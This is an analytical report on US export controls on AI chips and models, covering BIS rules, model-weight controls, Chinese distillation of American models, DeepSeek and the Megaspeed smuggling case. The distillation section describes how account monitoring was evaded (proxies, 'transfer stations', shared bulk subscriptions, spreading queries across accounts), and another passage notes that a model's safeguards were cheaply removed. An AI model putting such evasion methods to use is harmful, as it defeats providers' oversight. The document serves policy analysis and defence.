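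Even a good estimate won't change a policy that officials have adopted for other reasons. At the July hearing, members of both parties complained that BIS had added nothing to the Entity List for eight months. Critics attributed the lack of additions to trade diplomacy with Beijing. If they were right, a better list of Chinese front companies would have made little difference.

Secrecy also makes it hard for companies to challenge a rule. BIS issued the November rule as an "interim final" rule, so it took effect before the public could comment. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Commerce cited the 2018 export-control act as its authority for doing so. BIS did the same in 2022, and the Semiconductor Industry Association (2023), which represents American chip companies, commented three months after that rule came out. Companies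 have until 19 January 2027 to comment on the November rule.

BIS has good reason to hurry, since Chinese companies would learn exactly what to stockpile from a public proposal. Late comments can also still work. BIS changed some definitions in 2023 after companies objected to the 2022 rule. But companies can only argue about what they can see. A data-centre operator can explain why 12 million TPP is too low or why the definition of "linked" is unclear, but it can't show that BIS has overestimated smuggling through Brazil without knowing the estimate. The courts are unlikely to help, because the exemption that protects the Entity List from ordinary legal challenges also covers BIS's rules.

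Companies are in a stronger position when the dispute is about law. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements in the November rule about earlier data-centre deals "contestable". BIS presents the new control as a logical extension of the old ones, but a company that relied on BIS's 2009 and 2014 advice might see it as a reversal. Both sides can read that advice and argue about what it meant.

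Section 1758 partly addresses the problem of secret evidence by providing that at least half the members of a BIS advisory committee on emerging technology should hold security clearances, so that they can see the classified information behind a proposed control. BIS could ask a similar group to test the estimates for a chip rule and look for loopholes in the draft. But the people who know most about AI chips often work for companies that make or buy them, and advance knowledge of a rule would be very valuable to those companies. An adviser who kept the rule secret also couldn't ask colleagues to check a doubtful figure. Engineers from the Energy Department's laboratories would have less of a conflict of interest, but they would know less about what customers were planning to order.

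BIS could also publish a short, unclassified summary of its evidence for each country. For Malaysia, the summary might say that officials believe, with moderate confidence, that between 5% and 15% of the AI servers imported in 2025 went on to China, based on trade records, court cases and classified reports. (Those percentages are invented.) This would reveal very little about any source, and companies with better data could challenge it. It would also show Malaysian officials what Commerce is measuring, which would give them a better chance of satisfying it. Commerce has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter export controls.

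## Can the partnership cover AI models as well as chips?

The United States restricts AI chips mainly because of the models people can build with them. But a Chinese developer can also benefit from American AI without importing any hardware, by stealing a model or training its own on an American model's answers. BIS can do much less about either than about smuggled servers. Since November 2026 it has had no rule specifically for AI model exports, and the people best placed to stop a theft or a copying campaign work for AI companies or the FBI.

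### Why models are harder to control

The most valuable part of an AI model is its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on an ordinary hard drive. A thief with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could copy it in a little over two hours. The owner would still have the original, so an inspector would find nothing missing.

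Some developers, including most of the leading Chinese ones, publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Published software and technology generally fall outside the EAR, so exporters don't need a licence to pass on these "open-weight" models. They are also hard to trace. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which worked with the House's China committee to investigate American companies' use of Chinese models, points out that a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

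A developer can also learn from a model without having its weights. In distillation, the developer sends questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. This requires only access to an account, which can be the developer's or someone else's.

### The control on weights

BIS tried to control model weights through the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which is best known for its worldwide licensing of chips. The rule also covered some closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. The control applied to models trained with at least 10^26 calculations, according to BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). Reaching that threshold would take roughly 29,000 H100s running for 100 days at an average of 40% of their top speed.

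Exporters would have needed a licence to send such weights to many countries, although companies from the United States and certain allies could have used them abroad without one, except in countries under an arms embargo. The rule also covered some weights produced abroad on chips made with American technology, and it addressed the risk that a customer would train a model in the United States and take it home. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, BIS told American cloud companies to watch for diversion when they trained an advanced model for a foreign company's US subsidiary and then handed over the weights.

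BIS exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open one. This made sense because guarding a model achieves little when foreigners can download a better one. But the control would shrink whenever a Chinese company published a stronger open-weight model. In September 2026, according to the House committee, an American AI developer reported that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview. That American model had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. If BIS had judged models by that skill alone, Mythos Preview might soon have become exempt.

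The control was never tested. The Bureau of Industry and Security rescinded the rule in November 2026 and noted that it had never enforced it. Some general restrictions probably still apply to unpublished weights, for example if a company wants to send them to a customer on the Entity List.

A licence requirement wouldn't have stopped a thief, but it would have let BIS set security conditions for weights stored abroad and given the bureau records of where companies were sending them. The NSA could have used those records to decide which foreign data centres to watch for intrusions.

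### The May 2025 policy statement

In the month it announced that it would drop the Diffusion Rule, BIS (2025) issued a policy statement that approaches models through the chips used to train them. It covers three activities that may need a licence when a model is for a company with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo:

- sending AI chips to a foreign data centre that will use them to train the model
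- handing chips that are already abroad to a new user, or putting them to a new use, to train it
- helping to train it, if the helper is a US person.

An American engineer who fixes a training run at a data centre in Kuala Lumpur could need a licence for the work, even if no chips move.

In each case, the requirement depends on "knowledge" that the model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, awareness of a high probability of such use counts as knowledge, as it does elsewhere in BIS's rules. Companies also may not "self-blind", or avoid finding out what a customer is doing so that they can say they didn't know.

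The statement isn't a regulation, but it may still make it harder for companies to claim ignorance. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) argued that the guidance BIS issued that day itself gives exporters knowledge that can trigger a licence requirement. Miller & Chevalier was more cautious, saying that it might do so in some cases because BIS had now warned data centres about Chinese customers.

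Intelligence could help most with identifying particular customers, about whom a general warning gives little information. Suppose a data centre in Malaysia rents 400 H100s to a Chinese software company, too few to trigger the November rule's remote-access control. The NSA learns that the company is training a model to sort intercepted messages for the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, but the data centre doesn't know this. If BIS tells the data centre in an "is informed" letter that this work needs a licence, the data centre can no longer plead ignorance, and continuing without a licence would be a violation.

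The letter needn't explain how the NSA found out, though the Chinese company might guess why the data centre had suddenly dropped it.

BIS can also put a foreign company on the Entity List for this kind of training even if the company hasn't broken any export rule. The statement doesn't cover a military unit that downloads a finished model and runs it on chips it already has.

### Who notices, and who can act

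Theft, distillation and military use leave evidence in different places:

| Risk | Who may notice first | Who can act most directly | What BIS can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | The AI company, the FBI or the NSA | The company, the FBI and prosecutors | Restrict the chips needed to run the stolen model |
| Distillation | AI companies and cloud providers | The same companies, by closing accounts | Propose the developer for the Entity List |
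| Military use of a Chinese model | Intelligence agencies, or researchers who read Chinese papers | BIS and the departments that vote on the Entity List | Refuse licences and warn data centres |

An AI company's security staff might detect a theft of model weights by noticing an unusually large transfer out of its network. The NSA might also detect it if it was already watching the hackers. The FBI could then investigate, and prosecutors could bring charges under hacking and trade secret laws, which don't depend on the EAR.

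No export rule requires an AI company to tell BIS that somebody has stolen its model weights, though a report of the theft could reach BIS through the agents it has placed in FBI offices. The lack of a requirement may not matter much in the first few hours, when the urgent job is to shut the thief out. It matters more afterwards, because a Chinese company that wanted to offer the stolen model to millions of users would need a lot of chips. If BIS knew about the theft, it could look harder at orders linked to that company.

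There is very little public evidence that anyone has stolen a leading American model's weights. At a House hearing in June 2026, some witnesses said that decades of technology theft had strengthened Beijing, while others cautioned against broad measures aimed at China (Magnier, 2026, *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*). American officials have been much more specific about distillation.

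### The distillation advisory

Distillation can be done on a small scale and quite openly. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described choosing about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translating them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Reuters found this and other cases in a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which AsiaOne published as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

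In a public advisory issued in September, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI (2026) allege activity on a far larger scale. They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu) of extracting billions of tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies say the Chinese government was probably aware of this.

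The agencies say the companies hid their requests by sending them through cloud providers, websites that resell access to many models, and a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations". They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers. If one route was blocked, software automatically switched to another.

An AI company can easily miss such a campaign if it sees only its own customers. Suppose a developer wants answers to 3 million questions and spreads them over 1,500 accounts at three AI companies for 100 days. Each account would ask 20 questions a day, much like an ordinary user. The agencies therefore advise AI companies to compare their observations with those of other AI companies and cloud providers. They also suggest watching for new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits, and subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers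 to make the data less valuable.

Payments for AI model use would give Treasury's analysts little evidence, because they can be much smaller than payments for chips. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, ten billion tokens would cost $100,000. The eastern Chinese company that tried to get H100s through a Malaysian shell company was ready to pay $120 million.

The advisory is unusually detailed for a public document involving an intelligence agency. It names the companies, the American models they allegedly used and, in many cases, the skills they wanted to copy. Moonshot, for example, allegedly took "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train its Kimi K3 model. But the advisory omits the account records and prompts that would let outsiders check these findings.

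Some details also don't fit together. The agencies say that between late 2024 and mid-2025, DeepSeek trained its R1 and V3 models using a dozen American models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in September, many months after DeepSeek first released R1 and V3. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but the dates would still be wrong for Sonnet 4.5. Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI published for anyone to download and build on. These look like compilation mistakes and don't disprove the main accusation, but they make it harder to rely on any single entry, as BIS would have to do to act against one company.

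Chinese officials and companies had rejected similar accusations over the summer. In July, Moonshot denied that it had built Kimi K3 through distillation and credited its own innovations. The Chinese government accused Washington of AI "hegemonism" (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026). China's commerce ministry said it understood that many American companies had also distilled Chinese models (CNA, *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*, 2026).

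The two governments also discussed the subject privately in Chengdu that month. Commerce Department officials warned that some of the copying could be intellectual property theft. Chinese officials called distillation a standard technique and said they were open to acting where there was theft, but made no concrete commitments. Distillation is common and isn't illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models to build competing ones.

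### How much distillation explains

The agencies describe distillation as the core of the six companies' development strategy. A US official familiar with the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

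The agencies rest their judgement partly on the scale of the campaigns. This is fairly weak evidence, because the number of questions reflects how much the companies wanted the answers rather than how much the answers improved their models. The best test would be to train the same model twice, with and without the American answers, and compare the results. Only the developers can do that, although an intelligence agency might obtain their internal comparisons. A rougher test is possible from outside. If American companies blocked most distillation for a year and the gap grew sharply, the official would probably be right.

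If distillation explains most of China's progress, chip controls protect less of the American lead than their supporters hope. But Reuters notes that distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model can do, and that it still requires advanced computing power.

BIS could respond to distillation by proposing the companies for the Entity List, but Zhipu's case suggests that this wouldn't stop it. BIS listed Zhipu in January 2025, yet according to the advisory, the company had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. A listing makes it harder for a company to buy American chips but doesn't prevent it from paying a transfer station for a model's answers.

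The quickest route for this kind of intelligence is from the NSA and the FBI to the AI companies, largely bypassing BIS. The three steps the agencies want taken immediately are all addressed to AI companies. BIS would still benefit from the underlying reports, because a team that organises thousands of false accounts may also know people who can supply false end-user statements.

### DeepSeek and the Chinese military

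BIS has a stronger role if Chinese companies use American chips to train models for China's armed forces. American officials have said the most in public about DeepSeek. In June 2025, a senior State Department official told Reuters that the company had "willingly provided and will likely continue to provide support" to Chinese military and intelligence operations, and that this support went beyond access to its published models (Taipei Times (2025)).

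The official also alleged that DeepSeek had sought to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to evade export controls and was trying to use American chips remotely in data centres there. The official wouldn't say whether DeepSeek had succeeded or give more details about the shell companies, and had "nothing to announce" about sanctions. DeepSeek didn't answer questions about its Nvidia chips or the alleged shell companies, according to NDTV's *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*.

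DeepSeek's name appears more than 150 times in PLA procurement records, according to TVB News' *US official* (2025). This piece of evidence can in principle be checked, but a mention could mean that an army hospital bought a server with DeepSeek's free model already installed, or that a weapons laboratory hired DeepSeek's engineers. The second would be much more relevant to BIS's policy statement, which concerns models trained for a military-intelligence or weapons use.

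Proof of military use also wouldn't show that DeepSeek obtained its chips illegally. DeepSeek has said it trained V3 on H800s, which companies could legally sell to China until October 2023. To show that American chips reached the Chinese military's AI work illegally, officials would need to establish which chips DeepSeek used, how it got them, and for whom it trained the model. Officials may well have intelligence on all three points, but the public statements don't cover them all.

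Researchers have found firmer public evidence of Chinese military interest in AI, though it mostly concerns distillation. Reuters, drawing partly on work by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, reviewed more than 80 papers and patents. In one paper, researchers at a PLA intelligence and cyber-warfare unit described using OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise military source code. They then trained a Chinese model on the summaries so that it could run inside military networks. But GPT-3.5 was already an old model, and papers about experiments don't show what the armed forces deploy.

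The claims about DeepSeek apparently persuaded the officials who vote on the Entity List. Reuters reported in June 2026 that an interagency committee had approved DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies for the list the previous year, but that the administration had held off to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing (Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026)). A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman responded that China opposed American abuse of export controls.

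If the report is right, the route from intelligence to BIS worked in this case up to the last step, publication. Somebody wrote a proposal, and the departments found the evidence good enough. They decided afterwards not to publish, for reasons other than the strength of the evidence.

In October 2026 another department, Homeland Security, banned DeepSeek's technology from the IT systems of federal civilian agencies, according to *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026). The ban may protect government data, but it doesn't restrict DeepSeek's access to chips.

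### The government's model testers

The Commerce Department has its own experts on what Chinese models can do. They work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models but doesn't regulate them. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a scientific agency that, like BIS, belongs to Commerce.

In July 2026, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute published a preliminary assessment of how well Moonshot's Kimi K3 could carry out cyberattacks. One of the tests, ExploitBench, gives a model a known software flaw and measures whether it can develop a complete working attack (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Shen reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%.

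That result could have reassured officials only briefly. By November, the House committee had reported that the institute had found Zhipu's new model to be the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks so far. The committee added that users could remove the model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing power.

When Commerce gave CAISI its present name and mission in June 2025, it also said the center should coordinate on testing with the intelligence community, among other bodies. Little is public about how this works in practice. Each side can gather information the other needs. CAISI can measure a model's abilities once it can use the model, while an intelligence agency might learn about a model that a Chinese company hasn't released, or find out which chips trained it.

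BIS has not publicly cited a CAISI evaluation as the reason for any action. It listed Zhipu more than a year before the finding about Zhipu's new model. In November 2026, BIS added seven companies to the Entity List, citing the risk of chip diversion, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). None of the seven is a Chinese model developer.

CNAS wants Commerce to assess the national security risks of major models within 72 hours of their release, according to a Chinese translation of its report in Huxiu's *美方报告称中国先进AI系统威胁美国国家安全* (2026). These assessments could warn companies early about a dangerous model. They would be less useful to BIS, because a high score on a hacking test doesn't show who paid for the training or where the chips came from. They could still help intelligence agencies decide which developer to investigate first. If Zhipu's model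 is much better than analysts would expect from the company's known chip supply, Zhipu may have engineered the model very efficiently, distilled an American one, or obtained chips that BIS doesn't know about.

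## What does the Megaspeed case show?

Megaspeed is a data-centre company in Singapore that reportedly bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. US investigators suspect it of sending some of them to China, which Megaspeed denies. BIS opened an investigation in 2024 but didn't move to put the company on the Entity List until 23 November 2026. In the meantime, the Justice Department, Singapore's police and, reportedly, American spy agencies also took an interest in the company. This makes the case unusually useful for understanding how BIS deals with other agencies.

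The firmest evidence comes from two government statements. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs published *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) on 12 November 2026, and the US Commerce and Justice departments issued a joint statement on 17 November (Department of Justice, 2026). Much of the other evidence comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously, some of whom may have wanted another department to take the blame.

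### Two investigations of one company

According to the joint statement, Commerce noticed suspicious activity in 2024 while monitoring for possible chip diversion. The departments didn't say whether the first clue came from trade data, a tip or an intelligence report. In May 2025, Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026) links to a Fortune report that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attributed this decision to Megaspeed's refusal to open some boxes. The boxes could have been empty or held uninstalled servers.

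BIS agents inspected Megaspeed in person that same month with Singaporean law-enforcement officials. They also interviewed Alice Huang, then Megaspeed's chief executive, who is not related to Jensen Huang. Neither government has said what the inspectors found.

Singapore's police and customs service had been investigating Megaspeed and several other companies since February 2025 over possible false declarations about server purchases. The ministry said that no foreign government had asked for this investigation, and that Singapore first learned of American interest in Megaspeed on 24 June 2025, the day of the BIS inspection. By that account, both governments were investigating Megaspeed for about four months, and Singapore, at least, did not know about the other investigation.

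BIS may have kept quiet to avoid a leak, but it and Singapore each had information the other could have used. Singapore could see what the companies had declared when they sent the servers through its territory to Malaysia, and BIS could ask Nvidia what it had sold and to whom. Comparing the declarations with Nvidia's sales earlier might have shown which servers to look for during the inspection.

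### Singapore asks for help

On the day of the inspection, Singapore's police interviewed Alice Huang and impounded her passport. They wanted to know whether the servers had left Malaysia, contrary to what the companies had declared. Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' export controls, so the police were looking for a false declaration rather than a breach of BIS's rules. To prove a false declaration, they needed records from the places where the servers' journey began and ended.

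The companies whose records they wanted included Super Micro, the American server manufacturer whose co-founder now faces smuggling charges. The ministry said Super Micro had cooperated only to a limited extent. Singaporean officials raised this with the US authorities on 7 July 2025, and from September the police repeated the request several times to the Justice Department and the FBI. The ministry said that by November 2026 Singapore had received "limited information or assistance" about Super Micro.

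This complaint is narrower than some news coverage suggested, because the ministry didn't say that Washington had refused to discuss Megaspeed. American prosecutors may also have had a good reason to hold back information in 2025, since they were preparing a case that involved Super Micro's co-founder and would have wanted to keep it secret. That reason weakened once they announced the charges in March 2026, but Singapore was still complaining eight months later.

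The delay may have affected the police's decision about Alice Huang. In February 2026, they concluded that they had too little evidence to show that she had committed an offence over the declarations. They gave her a stern warning for knowingly providing inaccurate information about her role at Megaspeed, returned her passport and barred her from coming back. She left on 26 February, the month before the American charges became public. The police had to decide without much of what they had asked for, but nobody has shown that the American records would have changed the decision.

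Singapore is still investigating Megaspeed itself and six other people, none of whom has been in the country since the investigation began. Garekar (2026) asked the American agencies about the complaint for *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case*. The FBI didn't reply, and the Justice Department pointed to its March announcement. The two governments discussed Megaspeed in Washington in mid-November and agreed to keep talking.

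### An email from Nvidia's lawyer

The Commerce Department's inquiry into Megaspeed stopped suddenly in late 2025, the New York Times reported, citing current and former officials and others familiar with the case. Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026) reproduces a long extract. According to these sources, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, emailed the investigators in August 2025 to ask about the case. Contact from Nvidia was not unusual in itself, since the investigators had asked for its records three months earlier, but Teter wrote that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had given the company permission to get in touch.

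The agents turned down a meeting and forwarded the emails to Kessler. He replied that they should handle the case strictly by the book, a Commerce official told the Times (Stanciuc, 2026, *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in*). Some officials still thought Kessler's contact with Nvidia broke government procedure and could taint the case. At trial, for example, a defence lawyer might argue that an interested company had influenced the investigation. The Justice Department then reportedly asked Commerce to pause its work, and the case moved to Justice.

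In their joint statement, the two departments said that Justice took the lead in the criminal investigation after the June 2025 inspection. They gave no date for the transfer and didn't mention the email or a pause, although they said they were correcting inaccurate reports. Both accounts could be true, since Justice normally leads criminal cases and the email might have made it take this one sooner.

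The reports don't show that Nvidia got the investigation stopped. If officials moved the case to protect the investigation, Nvidia's email helped send Megaspeed to prosecutors, an outcome that a company trying to save a customer is unlikely to want. Nvidia had also put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list two months before the email. It is still unclear whether Kessler discussed an open investigation with Nvidia and, if he did, why and what he said. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia's contacts with Commerce influenced the case, according to Outlook India's *Did Nvidia's Intervention Affect A US Investigation Into Suspected China Chip Diversion?* (2026).

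### What the spy agencies reportedly knew

The intelligence in this case mainly concerned Alice Huang. US officials concluded that she was working for China's Ministry of State Security, a spy agency, according to New York Times reports summarised in Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). Jensen Huang has acknowledged a relationship with her, so it mattered beyond export controls. China called the spying claims smears, and Singapore said it had not investigated her for espionage. The US government hasn't published evidence that would let outsiders judge its conclusion.

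Unnamed officials have described three occasions on which senior people learned of the intelligence:

- In October 2025, someone briefed President Trump that Nvidia's chief executive had a relationship with a woman whom US officials presumed to be a spy.
- Before Trump's trip to China in May 2026, a highly classified memo on the subject went to senior officials. Marco Rubio, who is both Secretary of State and national security adviser, had overseen its drafting.
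- During the trip, Rubio briefed Trump after learning that Jensen Huang would be joining them.

Trump disputes part of this. When asked in November whether he had known at the time of the trip, he said, "No, I didn't hear about it then."

None of these accounts mentions BIS. Kessler or Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have received the memo, but that wouldn't mean the investigators did. It is also unclear when the suspicion arose. If an intelligence agency already had doubts about Alice Huang in June 2025, it could have helped the BIS agents prepare for their interview with her. If the doubts came later, the agents' notes could have helped counterintelligence officers. Either exchange may have happened in secret.

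The intelligence would have been much less useful for proving that chips went to China, because a spy can run a company that follows the export rules, and most smugglers aren't spies. The Times reported on 8 December, as cited by Oreskovic, that several Megaspeed executives had direct contact with a Chinese spy agency. That would have been similarly weak proof, since contact doesn't show that they worked for the agency or that it had any interest in the servers. But the committee that controls the Entity List needs only reasonable cause, and its members could fairly have seen such a connection as a reason to worry about where Megaspeed's chips would end up.

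### "Commerce has the pen"

On 13 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed Commerce for the delay in listing Megaspeed. He told CNBC that Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for Defense), the State Department and the US Trade Representative had favoured a listing "for months, but Commerce has the pen" (Lotz, 2026, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*). Commerce didn't immediately reply to a request for comment.

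Bessent was not a neutral source. The week before, he had confronted Lutnick about Megaspeed in the White House Situation Room, according to an Axios report described in Raw Story's *Lutnick left stammering after Bessent ambush in Situation Room over spy scandal* (2026). But he made the claim on the record, and the other departments he mentioned could easily have contradicted him if he had invented their support.

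Rogelberg (2026), in *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'*, reports him as saying that only Commerce had the power to restrict Megaspeed. That isn't quite right, because a majority of the committee can add a company over Commerce's objection. The Trade Representative has no vote, Treasury doesn't always take part, and Bessent didn't mention the fourth regular member, the Energy Department. If Commerce had voted against the listing and the other departments had voted as Bessent described, the results would have been as follows:

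| Does Treasury vote? | Energy's vote | For and against | Result |
|---|---|---:|---|
| No | For | 3–1 | The committee lists Megaspeed |
| No | Against | 2–2 | The dispute goes to more senior officials |
| Yes | For | 4–1 | The committee lists Megaspeed |
| Yes | Against | 3–2 | The committee lists Megaspeed |

So the best Commerce could have done in a vote was tie, which would have sent the matter to the higher bodies that settle disputes.

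Commerce chairs the committee, so it has more influence over when the other members receive a proposal and when BIS publishes the result. DeepSeek's listing reportedly stalled after the vote.

Bessent didn't say at what stage Megaspeed's listing stalled. If the chair never circulated a proposal, there was no vote for the other departments to appeal. If the departments had voted but BIS hadn't published the result, Commerce or the White House was delaying a decision already made. State and Defense may also have supported a listing in meetings but never sent the chair a formal proposal. They would then share the responsibility, because either could have sent one.

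### The listing and the new charges

Ten days after Bessent's interview, BIS filed a rule adding Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. The rule requires a license to send them anything subject to the EAR, and BIS will review applications with a presumption of denial. The seven include Megaspeed's Thai company and its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, so the group can't get around the listing by ordering through either one.

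BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips. Bot Mutiny points out that BIS didn't say a diversion had occurred. Megaspeed had previously denied wrongdoing and said it complied with all applicable American and local laws, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). Its Singaporean director also said the company had hired an American law firm to review its compliance with export controls, according to a Straits Times story that Garekar links to.

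The listing probably mattered less to Nvidia, which had stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months earlier, than to other suppliers. A server manufacturer or used-equipment dealer might not have known about Nvidia's private list, but could learn of the risk from the public notice.

On 8 December 2026, prosecutors went further than BIS had and announced charges against Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese citizen, in the Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). They allege that he ordered servers through companies he controlled to hide that the real buyers were Megaspeed and customers in China, and that he coordinated shipments to China. They also say that some of Megaspeed's customers had ties to the Chinese military. The charges appear to be US law enforcement's first official allegation linking Megaspeed to chip smuggling.

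Shao is a new defendant in the case against Super Micro's co-founder, Wally Liaw, and a sales manager, Steven Chang. *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* (Scribner, 2026) reports that he faces three conspiracy counts with a combined maximum of 30 years in prison. *Chinese missile parts supplier, Megaspeed linked in $2.5B Nvidia server smuggling case* (Viviani, 2026) describes him as the owner of a company that makes components for Chinese missile and radar systems. Shao and Chang are fugitives. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial. Prosecutors haven't charged Megaspeed or Nvidia in the case, and the Justice Department has said it has no evidence that Jensen Huang broke the law.

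The week before, Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee that diversion was hard for Nvidia to control because it probably began with its "customer's customer's customer". The new charges fit that description fairly well. If Shao's companies bought servers from Super Micro on Megaspeed's behalf, Nvidia's sales records might have shown only the sale to Super Micro.

The link between the two cases may also affect Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling, which relied heavily on both. If some of Super Micro's servers went to Megaspeed, the figures for the two companies could include some of the same chips.

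### Did BIS know too little?

A lack of intelligence doesn't explain why BIS took so long to list Megaspeed. BIS suspected the company in 2024, and by the end of June 2025 its agents had requested Nvidia's records, visited the site and questioned the chief executive. Nvidia, which had much less power to investigate, had seen enough to stop selling. BIS eventually based the listing on a risk of diversion, so it didn't need to wait for proof of smuggling.

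The visit may have gone well for Megaspeed, and BIS may have received the decisive evidence only in 2026. But that is hard to reconcile with Bessent's claim that four agencies had wanted a listing for months. Commerce would probably also have mentioned such evidence when it defended its handling of the case.

Better intelligence might have helped BIS understand how large the alleged scheme was. If the prosecutors are right, Shao placed orders in his own companies' names and also financed purchases for Megaspeed. A search for Megaspeed in export filings would miss his companies' orders. Treasury's analysts might have connected Megaspeed to Shao through payment records, and the NSA might have done so through an intercepted message. Prosecutors eventually made the connection, but they haven't said when or how. If it took them until 2026, earlier help from the intelligence agencies could have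 given BIS more companies to investigate and perhaps helped it stop some shipments.

### Did the criminal case get in the way?

Investigators preparing charges would normally want to delay a listing that could alert their suspects. The Justice Department reportedly asked the Commerce Department to pause its work in 2025, which is a legitimate reason for at least part of the delay.

The argument is weaker for Megaspeed than for a company that suspected nothing. Megaspeed had known since June 2025 that it was in trouble, because BIS had inspected it, Nvidia had cut it off and Singapore's police had taken its chief executive's passport. But investigators may have been more concerned about people outside the company. If they already suspected Liaw, Chang or Shao of supplying Megaspeed, a listing in late 2025 might have prompted the suspects to destroy evidence or leave the country.

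That concern should have eased in March 2026, when prosecutors charged Liaw and Chang, because the charges gave anyone involved in the alleged scheme good reason to expect an investigation. Prosecutors might still have hoped that Shao would travel to a country that would arrest him, or that Megaspeed's employees would keep talking to them. Yet BIS listed Megaspeed in November, while Shao was at large and before the charges against him were public. By then, the press had reported so much about the investigation that a listing could reveal little more.

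A pause in BIS's investigation also didn't automatically prevent a listing, because the committee could act on evidence it already had. If Justice asked the committee to wait, Commerce could have said so without giving details of the case, either when Bessent criticised it or in the joint statement four days later. The departments didn't mention the Entity List in that statement.

The criminal investigation could therefore explain most of the delay up to March 2026. It is a much less convincing explanation for the next eight months, unless Justice made a request that neither department has disclosed.

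### Did officials choose not to act?

Bessent's remarks suggest that Commerce was unwilling to list Megaspeed. President Trump partly supported that view on 16 November, when he said of Lutnick, "He might have delayed it." But he didn't make clear whether he knew this or was guessing.

In December, CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* described a wider problem. Dozens of Commerce investigations into suspected transfers of Nvidia chips to China had nearly stopped in 2025, according to passages quoted in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026). Investigators were so frustrated by interference from Lutnick and others that they began taking cases to the FBI. "Cases died inside Commerce," one former official said. Former officials also complained of "chaos" and "micromanaging" in CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's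 Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*.

These are serious allegations, but they come from insiders who may not have known why their superiors stopped a case. A manager might have stopped one because the evidence was poor or because the Justice Department asked. BIS agents also had such heavy caseloads that some investigations would have moved slowly under any leadership. But overwork doesn't explain very well why the investigators blamed interference.

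Commerce's spokesperson said that the department had been "aggressively enforcing its rules" and had acted "strictly by the book" over Megaspeed. In the joint statement, Commerce and Justice also said that the Trump administration had charged 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations, and that export-control penalties had increased eighteenfold compared with the Biden administration. These figures show that there was some enforcement, but they don't rule out what the insiders described. Prosecutors could have brought the charges in cases that BIS agents had taken to the FBI, and a few very large settlements could account for most of the increase in penalties.

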